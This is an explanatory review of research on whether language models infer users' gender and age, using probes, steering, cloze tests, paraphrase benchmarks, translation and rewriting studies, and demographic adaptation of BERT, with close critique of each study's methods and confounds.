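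On the French model, Magistral, the probe gave a woman's first name a more "female" score than a man's in 98.9% of comparisons. Across 50 occupations, the gender scores closely followed the real share of women in each job, with rank correlations of 0.79 to 0.87 in the three larger models. A word counter trained on "I'm a woman" would have learned almost nothing about "Connor" or "nanny", so the link between those words and gender must come from the chat model's own training.

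Bouchaud and Ramaciotti could check the training text of the smallest model, OLMo, because its developers publish it. In a sample of 10 billion tokens, they had GPT-5 label the gender of people mentioned in various jobs and sports. The share of women among the people mentioned in each job or sport correlated at about 0.8 with the gender that the probe read from the model when a user mentioned the same job or sport.

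These results show that chat models associate names and jobs with gender. Much older networks, which give each word one fixed vector, contain similar associations even though they have no user to model. The probe might therefore respond to a female-associated word whether it describes the user or someone else.

The Harvard team used cars to test whether its socioeconomic probe reflected a model of the user or simple word association. Viégas and Wattenberg describe running the probe on "I have a Rolls-Royce" and on a sentence in which George's friend has one, then repeating the comparison for brands from Kia upward. A classifier that adds up a weight for each word would count the Rolls-Royce equally in both sentences. Viégas and Wattenberg present the result as support for a model of the user and against word association.

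Bouchaud and Ramaciotti built a similar safeguard into their training messages, each of which also mentioned another person with different attributes. Their probes distinguished the user from the other person even in messages such as "I'm poor, but my rich neighbor thinks I'm wealthy". But their messages about names and jobs were all in the first person, so we can't tell whether "my neighbor is a nanny" would have moved the gender score as much as "I work as a nanny".

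Names, jobs and cars are facts about a person that a user can mention in any style, so a model that infers gender from "nanny" hasn't necessarily learned anything about how women write. None of the tests with names, jobs and cars includes stylistic cues such as hearts or "um".

### Probes on real people's writing

Chen and colleagues trained probes on role-played conversations, then tested them without further training on Reddit comments by people who had stated their gender. The probes were right 89.5% of the time. This test is harder than one on new conversations by the same two chat models, and the score is well above the 76% that Garg's word counts reached when trained on GPT-3.5's users and tested on Llama-2-Chat's. But the two figures come from different texts, so the comparison is only suggestive. Training a word counter on the role-played conversations and testing it on the same Reddit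 comments would settle whether the probes detect anything that word counts miss. Reddit comments also mix style with facts, so a probe can use phrases like "my husband" there, as it can in product reviews.

Results on real chats are much weaker. In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, a study from the research organisation Transluce, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) used PRISM, a collection of conversations between chatbots and people who had filled in a survey about themselves. They trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B to take in the original model's internal states and answer questions about them, such as which gender the model assumes the user to have. This decoder, rather than a linear probe, was their main tool. It named the user's true gender in 61% of cases, compared with 56% for asking the chat model directly. If women and men were about equally common, a coin toss would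 get 50%.

Choi and colleagues argue that a probe should recover the gender the model assumes, rather than the user's true gender. If a model takes a woman for a man and answers accordingly, a perfect probe would read "man". So they also measured the model's "revealed belief", the attribute its answers imply. After each PRISM conversation, they asked the model to write a Wikipedia infobox and an obituary for the user, and a second model judged which gender each text implied. They kept the conversations where both texts implied the same gender.

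The decoder matched this revealed gender 73% of the time, more often than a linear probe trained on users' true gender did. So the model's internal states hold some information about the gender it will assume, beyond what they hold about the user's real gender. Whether 73% is a good score depends on how unevenly the model's assumptions are split between men and women. If it assumed that 70% of users were men, always answering "man" would score 70%.

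The answer also depends on the request. When Choi and colleagues told the Llama models to write a story about the user, the main character was almost always female, regardless of the preceding conversation. They found only two requests without a strong bias of this sort, and only for gender in the smaller model. A model's apparent belief about the user may therefore come partly from the request, since "obituary" and "story" have their own associations with gender in the training text.

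Probes trained on stated attributes do badly in ordinary conversations. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained probes on three chat models, using everyday requests preceded by a sentence that revealed something about the user. Across attributes that included gender and education, the probes reached an F1 of 0.98 to 0.99 on new examples of the same kind, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on real conversations.

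Some of that drop comes from a change in what counted as the right answer. For the prefixed requests, it was the attribute the sentence had revealed, while for the real conversations it was the model's own answer to multiple-choice questions about the user. But when Holmov and colleagues trained probes on real conversations, using those answers as labels, the probes reached 0.70 to 0.72. The information was therefore available, but the probes trained on stated attributes had learned directions that mostly missed it. The Harvard probes may have transferred better because they were trained on whole conversations and because choosing between two genders is an easier task.

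The modest scores in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* also came from real people's conversations. The scores above 90% come from users who say who they are or play a role designed to reveal it.

### Changing the internal direction

One test of whether a model uses the information that a probe decodes is to change the internal state and look at the answer. In the simplest version, called steering, a program replaces the vector h at some layer with

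h′ = h + αv

where v is the direction found by the probe and α sets how hard to push. The user's message stays the same.

In an example from Viégas and Wattenberg, a user from Boston asked a chatbot how to get to Hawaii for a vacation. With the user's socioeconomic status set to "middle", the chatbot recommended flying and mentioned direct and connecting flights. With status set to "low", it replied that there were no direct flights from Boston. The answers contradict each other about whether direct flights exist, which doesn't depend on the user's income.

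Chen and colleagues repeated this kind of intervention on 120 requests. They report that steering had the same effects on the answers as stating the attribute in the text, and that the prices of suggested items rose step by step as they steered further up the status direction. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti steered along their gender direction and asked the model whether the user's name was more likely to be Luna or Max. The answers shifted from one name to the other as they steered more strongly.

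Steering shows that later layers respond to these directions, which word counts could never show, and in that respect it answers Garg's objection. It doesn't show whether an ordinary message moves the model far enough along the direction to matter. An experimenter can choose a large α, equivalent to the user declaring "I am a woman", while a real user may supply only a few hearts.

Steering can also change more than the attribute it is meant to target. Holmov and colleagues compared their interventions with random ones of the same size. They had compressed each internal state into 128 numbers, chosen so that a copy of the model given these numbers instead of the conversation would give the same answers about the user. Steering Llama 3.1 8B through these numbers flipped 78% of its answers about the target attribute. Directions computed from the full internal state flipped 21%, and random directions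 flipped 13%. In Qwen3-8B, random directions flipped 27%, so a changed answer isn't enough to show that a direction is meaningful.

Even the successful intervention on Llama flipped 37% of the answers about attributes it did not target. Pushing a model toward "female" may therefore also change its estimate of the user's income or politics, and any change in its advice may be due to those estimates rather than to gender.

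Choi and colleagues compared two versions of their decoder, one that used a single middle layer of the chat model and one that used all layers. Both read gender about equally well, but only the all-layer version could steer the model's answers reliably. When the team adjusted the internal states until the single-layer decoder reported a different gender, the model's answers changed much less. A good reading score can therefore come from a part of the network's state that has little influence on what the model writes.

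### Does an ordinary clue act through the direction?

A model's picture of the user can explain an answer only if a clue about the user changes the model's internal state and that change alters the answer. Chen and colleagues tested the first condition with probes and the second with steering. But even if both conditions hold, the clue could still affect the answer mainly in some other way.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti tested GPT-5's career advice by telling it only which sport a user did and asking it to choose between a typically male and a typically female occupation. It chose the male one in 82.7% of cases when the sport was associated with men. For sports associated with women, they report 62.5%. In the text this is the share of male occupations, but the chart's caption suggests it is the share that fits the stereotype. The advice differed by at least 20 percentage points on either reading.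 GPT-5's internal states aren't public, so nobody could check whether it guessed the user's gender or connected, say, boxing with engineering directly.

A stricter test keeps the clue in the conversation, removes the internal change it causes, and checks whether the answer goes back to normal. Yan, Wu and Le (2026) ran this test in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*. They had GPT-4o write matching versions of short chats, one neutral and the others with clues to the user's race, gender or age. Every chat ended with the same request for five films. They ran 50 sets of chats through five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and measured how much the clues changed the recommended films and the models' internal states.

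Clues that the user was a child changed the recommendations in all five models, and clues that the user was an adult changed them in two. When child clues produced a larger internal change, they also tended to lead to more recommendations of films that fit the stereotype, with correlations between 0.48 and 0.80. The correlations for gender were less consistent, ranging from −0.16 to 0.69. In three of the models, Yan and colleagues removed the part of the internal state that lay along the average direction of a clue. This could suppress the clue's effect on the recommendations, often more effectively than telling the model to ignore demographics. How well they could remove one attribute's influence without disturbing another's depended on the model and the attribute.

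This is the best evidence here that a clue affects answers through an internal direction that researchers can locate, but it is less certain what that direction represents. Yan and colleagues computed it by subtracting the model's state after a neutral chat from its state after the matching chat with clues, so it contains everything that differed between the two. Topic can therefore confound the direction, just as it confounds the text. If the clue was a question about playground games, part of the direction may represent playground games, and the model could recommend children's films for that reason without estimating the user's age.

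A chat in which the user asks about playground games for a niece would help to separate the two explanations. If the films and the internal direction changed as much as before, the model would be responding to the subject and not the user's age. Testing the effect of wording would take another comparison, because the study's results combine clues ranging from hobbies and food to slang such as "no cap". The same question would have to be written once in a teenager's style and once in a pensioner's, without any facts about either person.

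## Whose wording do models handle best, and whose do they use by default?

A model trained mostly on one group's text can work less well for other people, even if it infers nothing about who they are. The same imbalance could also affect its default writing style.

### Filling the same gaps as people

One way to look for a performance gap is to give people and models the same cloze test, in which they fill in a missing word, and compare their answers. The test suits pretrained models because they learn by predicting words. In *Sociolectal Analysis of Pretrained Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested 17 models, including several sizes of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, an early next-word predictor from OpenAI. For the human answers, they used an existing collection of 3,085 short English sentences, each missing its last word. On average, 104 of the 307 crowd workers completed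 each sentence, giving 35 different words between them.

Most of the workers had stated their gender, age, education and race. Zhang and colleagues divided each attribute in two: women and men, under 38 and 38 or older, less than 16 years of education and 16 or more, white and non-white. The combinations make 16 groups.

One of the sentences was "After waiting three hours, Cal whined and started to ___." Half the people wrote "cry" and 11% wrote "complain". A model's first choice was "run", with a probability of 12%, followed by "bark" with 8%, as if Cal were a dog. It gave "cry" 7%. The study's main score, precision at 1 or P@1, considers only the model's first choice:

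P@1 = 1 if c₁ is in W, and 0 otherwise

Here c₁ is the model's most probable word and W is the list of a group's most frequent answers. "Run" is not among the nine most common human answers, so the model would probably score 0 with most groups on this sentence. The model's score for a group is its average over all the sentences.

The large version of RoBERTa did best overall. Its scores ranged from about 58% to 65% across groups, a gap of 6.7 points. The largest GPT-2 had the smallest gap, 3.6 points, and a small model called ELECTRA had the largest, 10 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models "systematically disfavor young non-white male speakers". Scores were also low for older white speakers, so the results don't show a general advantage for older people.

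### How many people is that?

Only 47 of the workers were non-white, and they make up eight of the 16 groups. These must be the eight smallest groups, whose sizes (2, 3, 4, 4, 4, 9, 10 and 11) add up to 47. Young non-white men form two of the eight, one for each level of education, so the main finding depends on between five and 21 people.

A single person can change the result for a very small group. Zhang and colleagues also measured how often each worker gave the most common answer overall. The lowest group average, 58.1%, came from a group of three people, and the highest, 75.4%, from a group of two. In the group of three, two people gave the most common answer on 68% and 69% of sentences, and the third on only 37%. Without that third person, the group would have moved from last place to near the top.

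A model that always predicted the most common answer among English speakers would do worse on groups whose members often give other answers. Zhang and colleagues list less-educated young non-white men among the outliers in the human comparison, so the models' lower scores for these men may partly reflect how far their answers differ from the majority's.

Testing 17 models doesn't make up for the small number of people. If a few workers had unusual vocabularies or answered carelessly, every model would score badly on them. Group size can also affect the score directly, because a model's first choice is more likely to appear among many answers than to match a single one. Each worker completed about a third of the sentences, so a group of three supplied about one answer per sentence and the group of 51 about 17. The paper doesn't give the length of the list W or describe a correction for group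 size. But size can't explain the whole ranking, because the groups of older white speakers that models also handled badly had at least 19 people each.

The paper reports results only for the 16 combinations. Comparing all 165 women with all 138 men, or the 147 people under 38 with the 159 older ones, would have given much firmer results.

Zhang and colleagues also describe the effect of model size on fairness in two ways. In the abstract, they write that larger models reduce some of the gaps, "with the exception of BERT models". In the results, they report this reduction for ELECTRA and GPT-2 and the opposite for BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa. The two accounts are consistent only if "BERT models" includes ALBERT and RoBERTa, both descended from BERT. The scores match the results section. RoBERTa's gap grew from 4.9 points in the base version to 6.7 in the large one, while ELECTRA's shrank from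 10.0 to 9.0. GPT-2's stayed close to 4.9 in three sizes and fell to 3.6 only in the largest. With groups of this size, changes of a point or two don't establish a trend.

For *Are Pretrained Multilingual Models Equally Fair Across Languages?*, Cabello Piqueras and Søgaard (2022) recruited 60 people for each of four languages, balanced by gender and by whether the language was their first. Each person filled gaps in ten sentences from European Parliament debates. In German, XLM-R, a multilingual relative of RoBERTa, scored 24.0% for native-speaking women and 20.7% for native-speaking men. Among people who had learned German later, it scored 13.1% for women and 15.0% for men. In English, non-native women had the highest score.

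Each group gave about 150 answers per language, so the difference between native-speaking women and men in German is about five answers. The study is therefore better evidence of an advantage for native speakers of German than for either gender. Cabello Piqueras and Søgaard recorded people's ages but didn't analyse them.

### The earlier dispute about grammar

Researchers looked for performance gaps before pretrained models became common. Much of that work concerned taggers, which label each word as a noun, verb and so on, and parsers, which identify how the words in a sentence depend on each other. Hovy and Søgaard reported in 2015 that taggers trained on newspapers did better on text by older authors.

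The best-known study on gender is *Women's Syntactic Resilience and Men's Grammatical Luck*, published in 2019 by Garimella, Banea and colleagues. They used first names to infer the gender of 379 *Wall Street Journal* writers, three quarters of them men, whose articles linguists had annotated for grammar. They then trained three parsers, one on women's sentences, one on men's and one on an equal mixture. The parser trained on men's sentences did best on men's writing, parsing 83.2% of words correctly, compared with 81.2% for the parser trained on women's. On women's sentences, all three parsers scored between 83.1% and 83.5%. Garimella and colleagues concluded that women's syntax is easy to parse whatever the training data, while men had "lucked out" because they wrote most of the available text.

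Go and Falenska (2024), in *Is there Gender Bias in Dependency Parsing?*, could not reproduce this pattern. They rebuilt the parser, which no longer ran on modern systems, and trained each version six times from different random starting points. Training on women's sentences gave the best results for women, while for men, training on the mixture worked about as well as training on men's sentences. They didn't find the original pattern with a second type of parser or with German newspaper text either.

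Go and Falenska also found a flaw in the data. Garimella and colleagues had tried to match each woman's sentence with a man's of similar length, but their procedure selected too many long sentences by men. As a result, the men's sentences were 3.2 tokens longer on average, although in the full collection they were slightly shorter than the women's. Long sentences are harder to parse, which can explain why every parser in the new experiments did worse on men's writing. Sentence length can't fully explain the 2019 pattern, because Go and Falenska used the same selection of sentences and didn't find that pattern. The original study reported no significance tests, so chance is a plausible explanation.

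Garimella and colleagues made sure that no writer's sentences appeared in both the training and test data, but Go and Falenska don't mention doing this in their rerun. The small advantage they found in parsing women's sentences after training on women's sentences could therefore come from the same writers appearing in both sets. They also didn't rerun the tagging experiments. Even so, the original result, which Lauscher and colleagues cited in *SocioProbe* as evidence that gender bias extends to grammar, no longer supports that claim.

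### Questions in a younger or older style

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, are usually written in tidy prose by people whose ages weren't recorded. Researchers have therefore asked other models to reword the questions to test whether chat models handle some styles worse. *Exploring Robustness of LLMs to Paraphrasing Based on Sociodemographic Factors* (Arora, Karimi and Flek, 2025) used 1,954 multiple-choice questions about everyday social situations. Llama 2, a chat model from 2023, rewrote the situations in the style of a young, middle-aged or old person, and separately in a female, male or gender-ambiguous style.

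The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The chat models Llama 2 and Mistral answered without worked examples, while BERT and RoBERTa were first trained further on questions of this kind.

| Version | Llama 2 | Mistral | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.9 | 66.4 | 56.0 | 65.8 |
| Young (under 20) | 54.6 | 64.0 | 54.0 | 63.1 |
| Middle-aged (20–60) | 57.7 | 65.5 | 55.0 | 63.6 |
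| Old (over 60) | 56.8 | 65.5 | 55.1 | 63.3 |
| Female | 56.8 | 63.8 | 55.4 | 63.6 |
| Male | 57.6 | 64.3 | 55.2 | 63.4 |

Of the three age versions, all four models did worst on the young one. Scores on the young and old versions differed by about 41 questions for Llama 2 but only about five for RoBERTa. Two worked examples raised every score. They nearly closed the gap between the young version and the original for Llama 2 but widened it for Mistral.

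But the "young" wording is Llama 2's imitation of how young people write. Llama 2 used "totally" 753 times in the young version, and in one story a character "totally bailed on their stressful life" to go to Mexico for some "chillaxation". Few teenagers write like this, so the result shows that a caricature of young people's language can lower a model's accuracy, but not how much accuracy drops on real young people's writing.

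Rewriting can also introduce errors into the question. Arora and colleagues found that Llama 2 had changed the meaning or added something, often politeness, in 36% of the stories where the female version led to a wrong answer and the male version didn't, compared with 13% where the reverse was true. These errors could explain the small difference between the female and male scores. They are a less convincing explanation for the young version's score, because Llama 2's accuracy on that version stayed at about 54% after the team had the model redo the paraphrases that had strayed furthest from the original.

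Truong, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) used a larger version of this method, with more safeguards, in *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking*. They described 100 characters by their jobs, hobbies and interests, and created 12 variations of each, including teenage, adult, elderly, male and female versions. Two newer open models, from Google and Alibaba, rewrote questions as these characters might ask them. A model then checked that the answer could still be found in the rewritten text. The team also had the questions rewritten in standard American English, to separate the effect of a character's style from the effect of rewriting itself.

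Truong and colleagues tested ten models on reading comprehension, common sense and programming. A single model's performance varied by 15% to 80% across sets of characters, and most of the characters' styles led to worse results than standard prompts. These figures reflect every difference between characters, including native language and education, so they don't isolate the effect of age or gender. The researchers acknowledge that their generated styles may not match how people really write.

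Another approach is to measure how well a model predicts a text, without asking it questions. The usual measure is perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts the words better. In Arora and colleagues' data, GPT-2 had a perplexity of 125 on the young version and 80 on the old one. *Classist Tools* (Cercas Curry, Talat and colleagues, 2024) measured the perplexity of three newer models on dialogue from films and television series, and found that it tended to be higher for characters of lower social class. Scriptwriters invented this dialogue, and the comparison concerns class, but it points to another possible confound. If the younger people in a study are also poorer, an apparent effect of age may come from class.

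A direct test would use questions that younger and older people had written themselves. The questions would also have to be equally difficult, since a teenager's question about chemistry homework and a pensioner's question about a tax return may differ in difficulty as well as style.

### Translations that sound older and more male

One way to see whose wording a model uses by default when it writes is to give it text by a known author and check whether the result still sounds like that person. *You Sound Just Like Your Father* (Hovy, Bianchi and Fornaciari, 2020) did this with three commercial systems built for translation rather than chat: Google Translate, Bing and DeepL.

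The researchers chose about 400 Trustpilot reviews in each of five languages, split almost evenly between women and men and with ages that matched the country's population. The systems translated the German, French, Italian and Dutch reviews into English, and the English ones into the other four languages. For each language, the researchers had also trained classifiers on about 5,000 other reviews to guess the author's gender and age from short strings of letters. The gender classifiers were only moderately accurate, with F1 scores of 0.62 to 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. They could detect a large shift across 400 reviews, but couldn't reliably identify an individual author's gender.

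The classifiers attributed 47% to 49% of the original-language reviews to women, close to the true share. The table shows the percentages after translation by Google, Bing and DeepL, in that order.

| Other language | Translated into English | Translated from English |
|---|---|---|
| German | 37, 35, 35 | 59, 58, 58 |
| Italian | 37, 43, 36 | 45, 44, 41 |
| Dutch | 47, 47, 44 | 40, 43, 40 |
| French | 49, 48, 49 | 49, 52, 54 |

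German reviews changed most when translated into English. The classifier attributed only 35% to 37% of the translations to women, although women had written half of the reviews. The predicted ages also rose, mainly because the classifiers placed too many authors in their fifties. Hovy and colleagues suggest that the translation systems had learned from too much text by older men.

The results for German cast doubt on that explanation. All three systems made English reviews sound more female when translating them into German. An excess of text by men in the training data could explain this only if the English data had the excess and the German data did not. A difference between the languages would explain both directions more simply. For example, German reviewers of both genders might write more bluntly than English-speaking ones, and bluntness might be more typical of men in both languages.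 A faithful English translation of a German review would then sound male to a classifier trained on English reviews, and a faithful German translation of an English review would sound female.

Good human translations of the same reviews would help decide between these explanations. If they produced the same shift, the cause would lie in the languages or the classifiers, and otherwise in the translation systems. The results for French and Dutch also limit the general claim, since French hardly changed in either direction and none of the shifts from Dutch into English was statistically significant.

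### What chat models do to a draft

Rewriting within one language avoids the problem of comparing classifiers across languages. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) asked three chat models (GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro) to rephrase texts by people with known traits, correct the grammar or otherwise polish the writing. The instructions did not mention the author. The researchers trained classifiers on the original texts and applied them to both the originals and the rewrites.

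Rewriting lowered the average F1 for gender from 0.694 to 0.623, where random guessing would score 0.495. For age group, it lowered the average from 0.351 to 0.260, where guessing would score 0.244. The age classifiers had been only a little better than guessing, so a fall of similar size removed about 85% of their advantage, compared with about 36% for the gender classifiers. The polished texts still carried some signs of the author's gender but almost none of the signs of age that these classifiers had learned.

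After rewriting, the classifiers' new mistakes leaned strongly towards labelling authors as older than they were and slightly towards labelling them as male. The gender test seems to have used a collection of texts from the US Congress, since both contain 710 texts. Congressional prose is already formal, so rewriting might remove more from ordinary people's messages.

The "older" and "male" shifts may have a single cause, since some features of wording in the Facebook and blog data were typical of both men and older people. Polishing tends to make a text more formal and less chatty. A classifier trained on ordinary writing could label the polished text as an older man's even if the chat model had simply followed the conventions of edited prose, which women and young people also follow in job applications. Sounding "older and more male" therefore describes how the text compares with other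 people's casual writing, and doesn't show that the chat model copied older men.

The lower scores also don't prove that the information is gone. Sourati and colleagues used classifiers trained on unpolished text, so the classifiers had not learned any cues that might distinguish women's polished writing from men's. A classifier trained on rewritten texts could do better, which matters for anyone who wants to hide their gender or age.

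Sourati and colleagues also found that style in general became less varied when models rewrote texts. They used several features of each text to score the complexity of its writing, then measured how widely the scores varied. When Llama 3 rephrased 1,000 Reddit stories, the variance fell by half. Most other combinations of model and instruction also reduced it, but one, using Llama 3 to correct the grammar of research abstracts, increased it slightly.

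They also examined Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts from 2018 on. The variance declined in all three after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, although it had already been falling in the abstracts. The share of texts that a detector attributed to AI helped predict later declines in the stories and abstracts, but not in the news articles. These collections don't record who wrote each text, so the trend can't show whose style writers are converging on.

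## Does training on gender or age information improve a model's results?

Training a model with information about who wrote each text is an obvious remedy if the model works less well on some people's wording. Three studies published between 2013 and 2020 reported that gender or age information improved results slightly, but later experiments with BERT produced most of the same improvement without it.

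### Small gains before BERT

Volkova, Wilson and Yarowsky (2013), in *Exploring Demographic Language Variations to Improve Multilingual Sentiment Analysis in Social Media*, looked for words whose emotional tone depends on the writer's gender. On Twitter, women tended to use "weakness" positively ("Chocolate is my weakness!") and men negatively. To find such words, the team started from lists of positive and negative terms and gave each word t a score for each gender g:

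p(+ | t, g) = c(t, P, g) / (c(t, P, g) + c(t, N, g))

c(t, P, g) is the number of times the word appears with a positive term in tweets by that gender, and c(t, N, g) is the number of times it appears with a negative one. If a word appears with positive terms in 60 tweets by women and with negative terms in 40, its score for women is 0.6. If the counts for men are 30 and 70, its score for men is 0.3, and the word is a candidate for separate treatment.

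Volkova and colleagues gave these gender-specific word lists to simple classifiers. With logistic regression, the best-known type, accuracy at telling positive from negative English tweets rose from 71% to 73%, a gain of about 19 tweets out of the 943 tested. F1 rose from 0.80 to 0.82 in English, and by 0.01 in both Spanish and Russian. When the researchers shuffled words between the female and male lists, English accuracy dropped to 70%, so the gain didn't come just from having more features. Adding only the author's gender, as a single yes-or-no feature, brought no significant improvement.

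*Demographic Factors Improve Classification Performance* (Hovy, 2015) used word embeddings, which give each word a fixed list of numbers learned from the words around it. Hovy trained one set on Trustpilot reviews by women, another on reviews by men, and a third of the same size on a mixture. Hovy then trained a classifier on women's reviews and tested it on other reviews by women, and did the same for men, for reviewers under 35 and for those over 45. The table shows the average F1 scores over five countries.

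| Task | Gender: mixed | Gender: separate | Age: mixed | Age: separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 61.92 | 62.16 | 55.89 | 56.44 |
| Topic | 55.95 | 56.43 | 53.22 | 53.26 |
| Guessing the other attribute | 59.15 | 59.53 | 57.05 | 57.59 |

Every average improved, but none by more than 0.55 points. Hovy calls the gains consistent, which is true of the averages but less true of individual countries. The separate models scored higher in 23 of the 30 individual comparisons, and eight of those gains were significant. Among the other seven, the only significant difference was on German topics, where separating reviewers by age lowered the score by 1.5 points.

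Women most often reviewed pet suppliers and men most often reviewed computer shops. To limit the topic confound, Hovy used only five categories common to both groups in the topic test, with equal numbers of reviews from each group. But women and men may still have bought different things within a category. A classifier trained on one group's reviews could benefit from that difference even if both groups wrote in the same style.

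### Groups on Reddit

Welch, Kummerfeld and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Demographic Word Embeddings*, applied the idea to predicting the next word. They searched Reddit for users who had stated their gender, age, religion or location, then learned a general embedding for each word plus an adjustment for each group. "Health", for example, could get one adjustment for authors under 30 and another for older ones. They used these embeddings in a recurrent network, an older design than the Transformer.

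On posts by users with at least two known attributes, the gender adjustments lowered perplexity from 116.0 to 109.4, and all four attributes together lowered it to 107.7, a total gain of about a tenth of a bit per word. Enlarging the general embeddings brought almost no benefit, so network size doesn't explain the gain.

But some of the gain can't come from knowing the author's group. Location adjustments alone lowered perplexity to 109.7, almost as much as gender adjustments did, although the team knew the location of only 17% of these users and gave the rest an adjustment for "unknown". Welch and colleagues suggest that not disclosing a personal detail may itself predict how someone writes. A second set of embeddings might also help no matter how users are grouped. A test with randomly assigned groups, like Volkova and colleagues' shuffled lists, could check this.

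The estimate is cleaner for users whose four attributes were all known. For them, the general embeddings had a perplexity of 112.1. Adding gender information lowered it to 109.9 and adding age lowered it to 110.3, while adding location raised it slightly, to 112.9. The improvement of about 2% from gender or age fits the argument that group information can help a little on many words.

### Adding author groups to BERT's training

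None of these experiments used a pretrained Transformer. In *Can Demographic Factors Improve Text Classification?*, Hung, Lauscher and colleagues (2023) tested whether one would show the same gains. They used demographic adaptation, which is extra training meant to teach a model how wording varies with author group before the model is used for a task.

Their reviews came from the same Trustpilot collection as Hovy's, covering the United States, Britain, Denmark, Germany and France. They began with multilingual BERT, an encoder model pretrained on 104 languages, and continued its training on 200,000 reviews for gender or 100,000 for age, split equally between the groups. During this stage, the model was trained both to fill in masked words, as in ordinary pretraining, and to predict the reviewer's gender (woman or man) or age group (under 35 or over 45).

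Hung and colleagues trained the model to predict the group in two ways. The whole-text version used a vector that represents the entire review, which they expected to favor complex patterns such as syntax. The word-level version used the vectors of the masked words, which they expected to favor simpler differences in vocabulary.

Each job has a loss, a number that is high when the model gives the right answer a low probability. The two losses are on different scales, so adding them directly could let one dominate. Hung and colleagues adjusted each loss first:

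L̃ₜ = ½(e^(−ηₜ) Lₜ + ηₜ)

The subscript t stands for the job, either filling in words or predicting the group. Lₜ is the ordinary loss for that job, and L̃ₜ is the adjusted one. The network learns ηₜ, the logarithm of a variance that expresses how uncertain the job is, during training. The loss is multiplied by e^(−ηₜ), so a larger ηₜ gives the job less weight. Adding ηₜ at the end prevents the network from lowering the total by giving both jobs almost no weight. Training minimizes the sum of the two adjusted losses.

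For a given Lₜ, the adjusted loss is lowest when ηₜ = log Lₜ, which makes the weight 1/Lₜ. If the loss is 2 for predicting masked words and 0.5 for predicting the author's group, the weights settle near 0.5 and 2, and both weighted losses are about 1. Halving either original loss then lowers the total by the same amount, so training doesn't favor one task over the other.

After this stage, Hung and colleagues fine-tuned the models to label reviews by sentiment (one, three or five stars) and by topic. They compared the adapted models with the original BERT and with a BERT trained further to fill in masked words in the same reviews, without predicting the author's group. Only the second comparison isolates the effect of the author information, because training on any Trustpilot text teaches a model how people write reviews.

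### What the group labels added

The table shows average F1 over the five countries, on test sets with equal numbers of reviews from each group. The monolingual models are separate BERTs for English, German, French and Danish.

| Model and extra training | Gender: sentiment | Gender: topic | Age: sentiment | Age: topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual, none | 67.0 | 61.4 | 60.2 | 58.0 |
| Multilingual, plain | 68.0 | 62.2 | 60.5 | 59.1 |
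| Multilingual, adapted (whole text) | 68.1 | 62.0 | 60.8 | 59.3 |
| Multilingual, adapted (words) | 68.6 | 62.1 | 60.5 | 59.4 |
| Monolingual, none | 68.5 | 62.8 | 61.2 | 59.9 |
| Monolingual, plain | 68.7 | 63.0 | 62.9 | 60.9 |
| Monolingual, adapted (whole text) | 69.3 | 63.0 | 62.4 | 60.5 |
| Monolingual, adapted (words) | 69.2 | 63.2 | 61.8 | 60.4 |

The best gender-adapted version of the multilingual model improved the sentiment score by 1.6 points. Extra training without gender labels improved it by 1.0, so at most 0.6 points came from the labels. The labels gave no additional improvement on topic classification.

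Monolingual models adapted with age labels scored slightly lower on both tasks than models given extra training on the same reviews without labels. On sentiment, the whole-text version scored 0.5 points lower and the word-level version 1.1 points lower. In Germany, the word-level version scored 54.0, compared with 57.1 for a BERT with no extra training.

Even the original multilingual BERT scored about five points higher on sentiment than Hovy's gender-specific classifiers on much the same reviews. The comparison is rough because the two studies divided the data differently, but general pretraining clearly raised scores by far more than the quarter of a point Hovy gained from using gender information.

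### Language skill and review style

Hung and colleagues introduced the monolingual models to control for language proficiency. Multilingual BERT divides its capacity among 104 languages, so further training on Danish or French text could improve it regardless of who wrote the text. A model that already handles Danish well has less to gain from this. As expected, the word-level gender version's gain over the original model on sentiment shrank from 1.6 points with multilingual BERT to 0.7 with the monolingual models.

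However, the best gender-adapted version beat plain extra training by the same 0.6 points with both kinds of model. Better language skills can explain the gain shared by plain and adapted training, but not the additional 0.6 points.

The remaining advantage is still uncertain. For the monolingual models, more than half of it comes from France, where plain extra training lowered the score from 68.6 to 67.6 and the whole-text version reached 69.3. Over the other four countries, the advantage averages only 0.3 points, and in Britain plain extra training scored higher. The comparison also favors adaptation because it uses the better of two adapted versions, and which version was better depended on the kind of model. Hung and colleagues report that the monolingual gains over plain extra training are not statistically significant.

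In another control, the team changed the source of the extra text. If a model had learned how women and men write in general, it should benefit whether the extra text came from social media or reviews. The team adapted English BERT for gender on the *RtGender* posts and for age on the Blog Authorship Corpus, then tested it on American and British reviews.

Sentiment scores were lower than with training on reviews, by an average of 1.0 point for the word-level gender version and 0.8 for plain extra training. Subtracting these losses from the earlier English scores puts both below a BERT with no extra training. For age, sentiment scores were 0.7 points lower with both kinds of training. The benefit therefore depended heavily on training on reviews.

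That is good evidence that the gains came from learning the genre, though it doesn't prove that the models learned nothing about gender. Gender differences in public figures' Facebook posts may not hold in hotel reviews, just as differences between bloggers changed with the type of entry. A model could learn the differences in the Facebook posts correctly and still do no better on the reviews.

### Two conclusions in one paper

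Hung and colleagues ran a meta-regression, treating each of their earlier results as a data point, to separate the influences on those results. They fitted a linear formula to predict how much a model's score would change after extra training. The inputs were the country, the training method, whether the training text came from reviews, whether the model was monolingual, and which group had written the test texts. They then removed one kind of input at a time to see how much worse the predictions became.

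For gender and sentiment, the formula's typical error was 0.92 points with all inputs, 0.98 without the training method, and 0.97 without the country. The training method therefore helped predict the results, but barely more than the country did. For age and topics, removing the country increased the error most.

They conclude from this and the test scores that gender adaptation "generally leads to downstream gains" but age adaptation does not. Yet in the final section they call the impact of demographic aspects "negligible", and in the abstract they say the gains do not come from demographic knowledge.

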